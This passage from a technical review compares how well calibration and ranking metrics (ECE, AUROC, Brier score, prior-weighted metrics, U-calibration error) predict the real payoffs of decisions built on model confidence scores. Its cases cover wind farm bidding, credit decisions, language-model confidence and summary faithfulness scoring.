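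The comparison favours the new metrics, because Schneider and colleagues drew the payoff costs from the same priors they built into the metrics. For a fairer test, they made the prior wrong by moving the peak of the actual thresholds from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 without changing the metric. The metric's agreement with the payoff fell only slightly, even at 0.9, where users resemble those who fear wrong answers from a language model. A wrong prior did less damage here than in the example of X and Y, perhaps because some of the ten models were better than others at nearly every threshold.

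Every metric did poorly on picking items in the classification task. On one dataset, the new metric had a tau of −0.11. Schneider and colleagues suggest that picking the top 1% may be so easy on small datasets that all the models pick only good items, which leaves no difference between the models to rank. In a further experiment with more than two categories, the Brier score did as well as the new metric.

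### Wind power, credit and loans

Schneider and colleagues then used payoffs they had not designed. A wind farm operator has to bid at noon to sell electricity for each hour of the next day. If the farm produces more or less than the bid, the operator settles the difference at a balancing price that nobody knows in advance. When the forecast is very uncertain, not bidding can be better.

The ten regression models were trained on data from a Belgian wind farm for June to November 2024, and a fixed bidding rule turned their forecasts for December into bids. The 100 test sets were random samples of the days in December, and the payoff was the total income. For 11 pm on 3 December, most of the models led to a bid that lost money, but the uncertainty from linear regression was high enough for the operator to stay out of the market.

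| Metric | Median tau | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| AURC | −0.07 | −0.42 to 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.07 | −0.38 to 0.56 |
| Prior-weighted, predicting or abstaining | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Prior-weighted, picking k items | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

Even the new metrics align only weakly with income. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a tau of 0.16 means that the metric and the income put 26 pairs in the same order and 19 in the opposite order. Guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Schneider and colleagues describe the alignment as stable and positive, but both intervals include negative values. All the samples come from the same 31 days at one wind farm, so they don't show what would happen in another season. The result is stronger evidence against the standard metrics than for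 the new ones, because ECE matched the income order on only 17 of the 45 pairs.

The other two cases are about lending. In the first, a bank approves or refuses credit. A default costs the bank 75% of the customer's credit line, and refusing a good customer costs it the profit it would have made, so each customer has a different threshold. Averaged over two datasets, the prior-weighted metric for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the bank's payoff, even though the thresholds in one dataset were far from the prior. In the second case, an investor with a budget of 15,000 picks the most promising of many risky loans. The metric for picking k items agreed second best with the investor's payoff.

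These experiments covered classification and regression, where each model predicts the same known outcome, and none used generated text. Schneider and colleagues recommend adding at least two prior-weighted metrics to the usual ones, each for a different kind of decision. No one has tested whether this would improve the choice of scoring methods for language models.

### Disagreement on language models

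For text, there is more evidence on whether the standard metrics agree with each other than on whether they agree with payoffs. Tao and colleagues ranked their 80 language models by ECE and by AUROC and compared the two rankings. The correlation was generally low, and almost zero when the confidence came from hedging words.

This limits how well the two rankings can predict any payoff. Unrelated rankings disagree on about half of all pairs of models, and only one can be right about each of those pairs. Even if both are right about all the other pairs, they match the payoff on 75% of pairs on average, which is an average tau of 0.5.

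AUROC can also be high for reasons that have little to do with a model's knowledge of its own errors. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of uncertainty. The second model, which scored the hedging words, tended to rate such replies as very uncertain. Because many of them were wrong, this raised AUROC. A developer could catch some of these replies with a simple format check.

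The two metrics can also agree. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested three kinds of confidence on SimpleQA with an open Qwen model.

| Confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 16 answers | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Probability of the reply "True" | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The calibration error is a version of ECE that squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root. The first method differs so much from the other two that either metric is enough to identify the best one.

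Matta and colleagues argue that confidence should also obey the laws of probability. A two-step question, such as where a film's director was born, can't be easier than the second step alone, in which the director's name is given. But the agreement score gave the full question higher confidence than the second step in 31% of cases. Stated confidence broke the rule in only 4.9% of cases, because it was nearly always close to 100%. Used alone, this check would therefore favour stated confidence, the least useful of the three scores. Such a contradiction also harms a user who decides one question at a time only if it moves an answer's confidence across the threshold t.

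Another of their checks is more practical because it needs no labelled answers. The confidences for all the different answers to one question should add up to 1. The sum of the stated confidences was off by 5.1 on average because the model was almost certain of several incompatible answers. At most one of these answers can be right, so a developer can tell that the confidence is far too high before grading any of them.

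*Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024), an older study of generated text, compares AUROC, a ranking metric, with the accuracy of the resulting decisions. It covers 11 methods that score whether a text is faithful to its source, tested on nine datasets. The table shows the three methods with the highest AUROC, and their accuracy when the cut-off was set using the other datasets or data from the same domain, such as other summaries.

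| Method | AUROC | Accuracy, cut-off from other datasets | Accuracy, cut-off from the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.815 | 74.1% | 77.7% |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.814 | 70.6% | 76.8% |
| Q² | 0.807 | 75.7% | 77.6% |

ANLI had the highest AUROC, but Q² led to the best decisions when the cut-off was fitted to other datasets. These differences are small, but some methods failed badly on single datasets. On SummEval, a set of summaries, the FactCC method had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of 18.4% when its cut-off came from logistic regression fitted to the other datasets. Two more methods had accuracies of 18.4% and 18.5%. The cut-offs evidently rejected almost every summary. About 82% of the summaries were faithful, so accepting all of them would have been far more accurate.

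### The case for ranking metrics

The last column of that table also supports using AUROC, because ANLI matched Q² again when the cut-off came from similar texts. If a developer can set a suitable cut-off later, an evaluator might reasonably ignore the scores' absolute values and test only their order.

This argument is strongest when the task is still unknown. In *URL*, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) study image models that a company trains and others apply to new kinds of pictures. The original categories no longer apply, so there is nothing to calibrate the scores against. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore use AUROC, which accepts scores on any scale, and note that ECE also has loopholes. A user with labelled examples can recalibrate a well-ordered score later.

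But their results show that the order itself may not carry over to a new task. They trained models with eleven kinds of uncertainty score on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on unfamiliar types of birds, cars and products. Most models had an AUROC above 0.7 on the original categories. On the new ones, the best method averaged 0.57, compared with 0.68 for a model trained on those categories. The rank correlation between the old and the new AUROC was 0.09. If the same is true of text, a score's AUROC on trivia questions is a poor predictor of how well it will rank answers about tax law, and recalibration won't help.

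A method with a higher AUROC can also have a lower payoff on the same task, even with the best possible cut-off. Suppose a method ranks one wrong answer first, then six correct ones, then three wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.75. Method B from the earlier example ranks three correct answers first, then four wrong ones, then three correct ones, for an AUROC of 0.5. With the best cut-off for L = 1, the first method earns 5 points and B earns 3. At L = 3 both earn 3. At L = 9 B still earns 3, but the first method earns nothing, because accepting any of its correct answers means also accepting the wrong one at the top. AUROC misses this difference because it gives equal weight to every pair of correct and wrong answers, even though the top of the list matters most to a user with a high penalty.

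### What calibration guarantees when costs are unknown

Another defence of calibration is that it protects users whose costs the evaluator will never know. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) consider a forecaster whose probabilities are used by people with any payoffs between −1 and 1. They prove that doing well on a single proper score, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee a good result for all of these people. Good calibration can, although a weaker condition is enough.

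The guarantee concerns regret, which is how much better a user could have done in hindsight. Its size depends on what the user could have done instead, and methods A and B from the ten-answer example show two possibilities. A's scores separated the right answers from the wrong ones but were all above 0.9. B gave three of the right answers a lower score than any wrong one.

| Method and penalty | Points from trusting the score | Best single action for all ten | Best action for each confidence value |
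|---|---|---|---|
| A, L = 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A, L = 3 | −6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, L = 1 | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| B, L = 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The U-calibration error compares the first column of points with the second and takes the largest regret over all users with bounded payoffs. At L = 3, B's user has no regret by this standard, although B's scores are badly calibrated. At L = 1, the same user would have earned 3 more points by answering everything.

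Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, introduced a stricter measure, the calibration decision loss. It compares the first column with the last, where the user knows how often answers with each confidence are correct. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) describes the benchmark in the last column as the calibrated version of the same predictor. The loss is again the worst case over all decisions, this time with payoffs between 0 and 1. Unlike U-calibration error, it is zero only for perfectly calibrated scores. Bairaktari and colleagues use the calibration decision loss as their target because a low value limits every user's regret, whatever the decision.

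Both measures have bounds for a forecaster who learns from the outcomes, even if an adversary chose those outcomes in advance. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method whose expected total U-calibration error over T forecasts grows no faster than √T, so the bound on average regret per forecast falls tenfold with a hundred times as many forecasts. No method can do as well on ordinary calibration error, which in the worst case grows at least as fast as T^0.528. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) reports that Hu and Wu's method achieves the √T rate for their stricter measure, up to logarithmic factors.

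A language model with fixed confidence scores has no such guarantee, because nobody updates the scores after each outcome. But an evaluator can calculate the U-calibration error on a test set. For yes-or-no outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues show that checking one decision threshold at a time is enough to estimate users' worst regret to within a factor of two.

When there are more than two outcomes, checking the calibration of each one separately is not enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome and still leave some users with large regret. Checking all the probabilities together is often impractical because there are so many possible forecasts. For example, if software assigns support tickets to eight categories and rounds each probability to the nearest tenth, there are 19,448 possible forecasts, about twice the number of tickets in Gupta's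 test set.

*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) avoids this by measuring calibration for a given payoff. The evaluator uses the probabilities to predict the payoff of each decision, groups decisions with similar predictions, and compares the predicted payoffs in each group with those the user received. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (2026), which extends the method, explains that a small error means predicted and actual payoffs agree on average in every range of predicted payoff. For example, the evaluator could collect all tickets with a predicted cost of about 0.5 and check whether their actual cost averages 0.5. This method needs far fewer examples, but it protects only users whose payoffs the evaluator has included.

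All these measures compare a user's actual payoff with the payoff predicted from the same scores, or with the payoff the user could have earned by using them differently. They don't measure whether the scores were informative. Method X has no error on any of these measures, but many users are better off with Y.

A bound may also fail to show which of two closely matched methods is better. Suppose two methods have equally informative scores, with ECEs of 0.02 and 0.03. The earlier formula limits the loss from miscalibration to 2(1 + L) times the ECE, so a user with L = 3 loses at most 0.16 points per question with the first method and at most 0.24 with the second. The first might actually lose 0.10 and the second nothing, if the second's errors in confidence never move a score across the user's threshold. Schneider and colleagues make this objection to using such guarantees for benchmarks,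 since the difference between two methods can be smaller than the loss the bound allows. To choose between them, an evaluator has to calculate each method's actual payoff.
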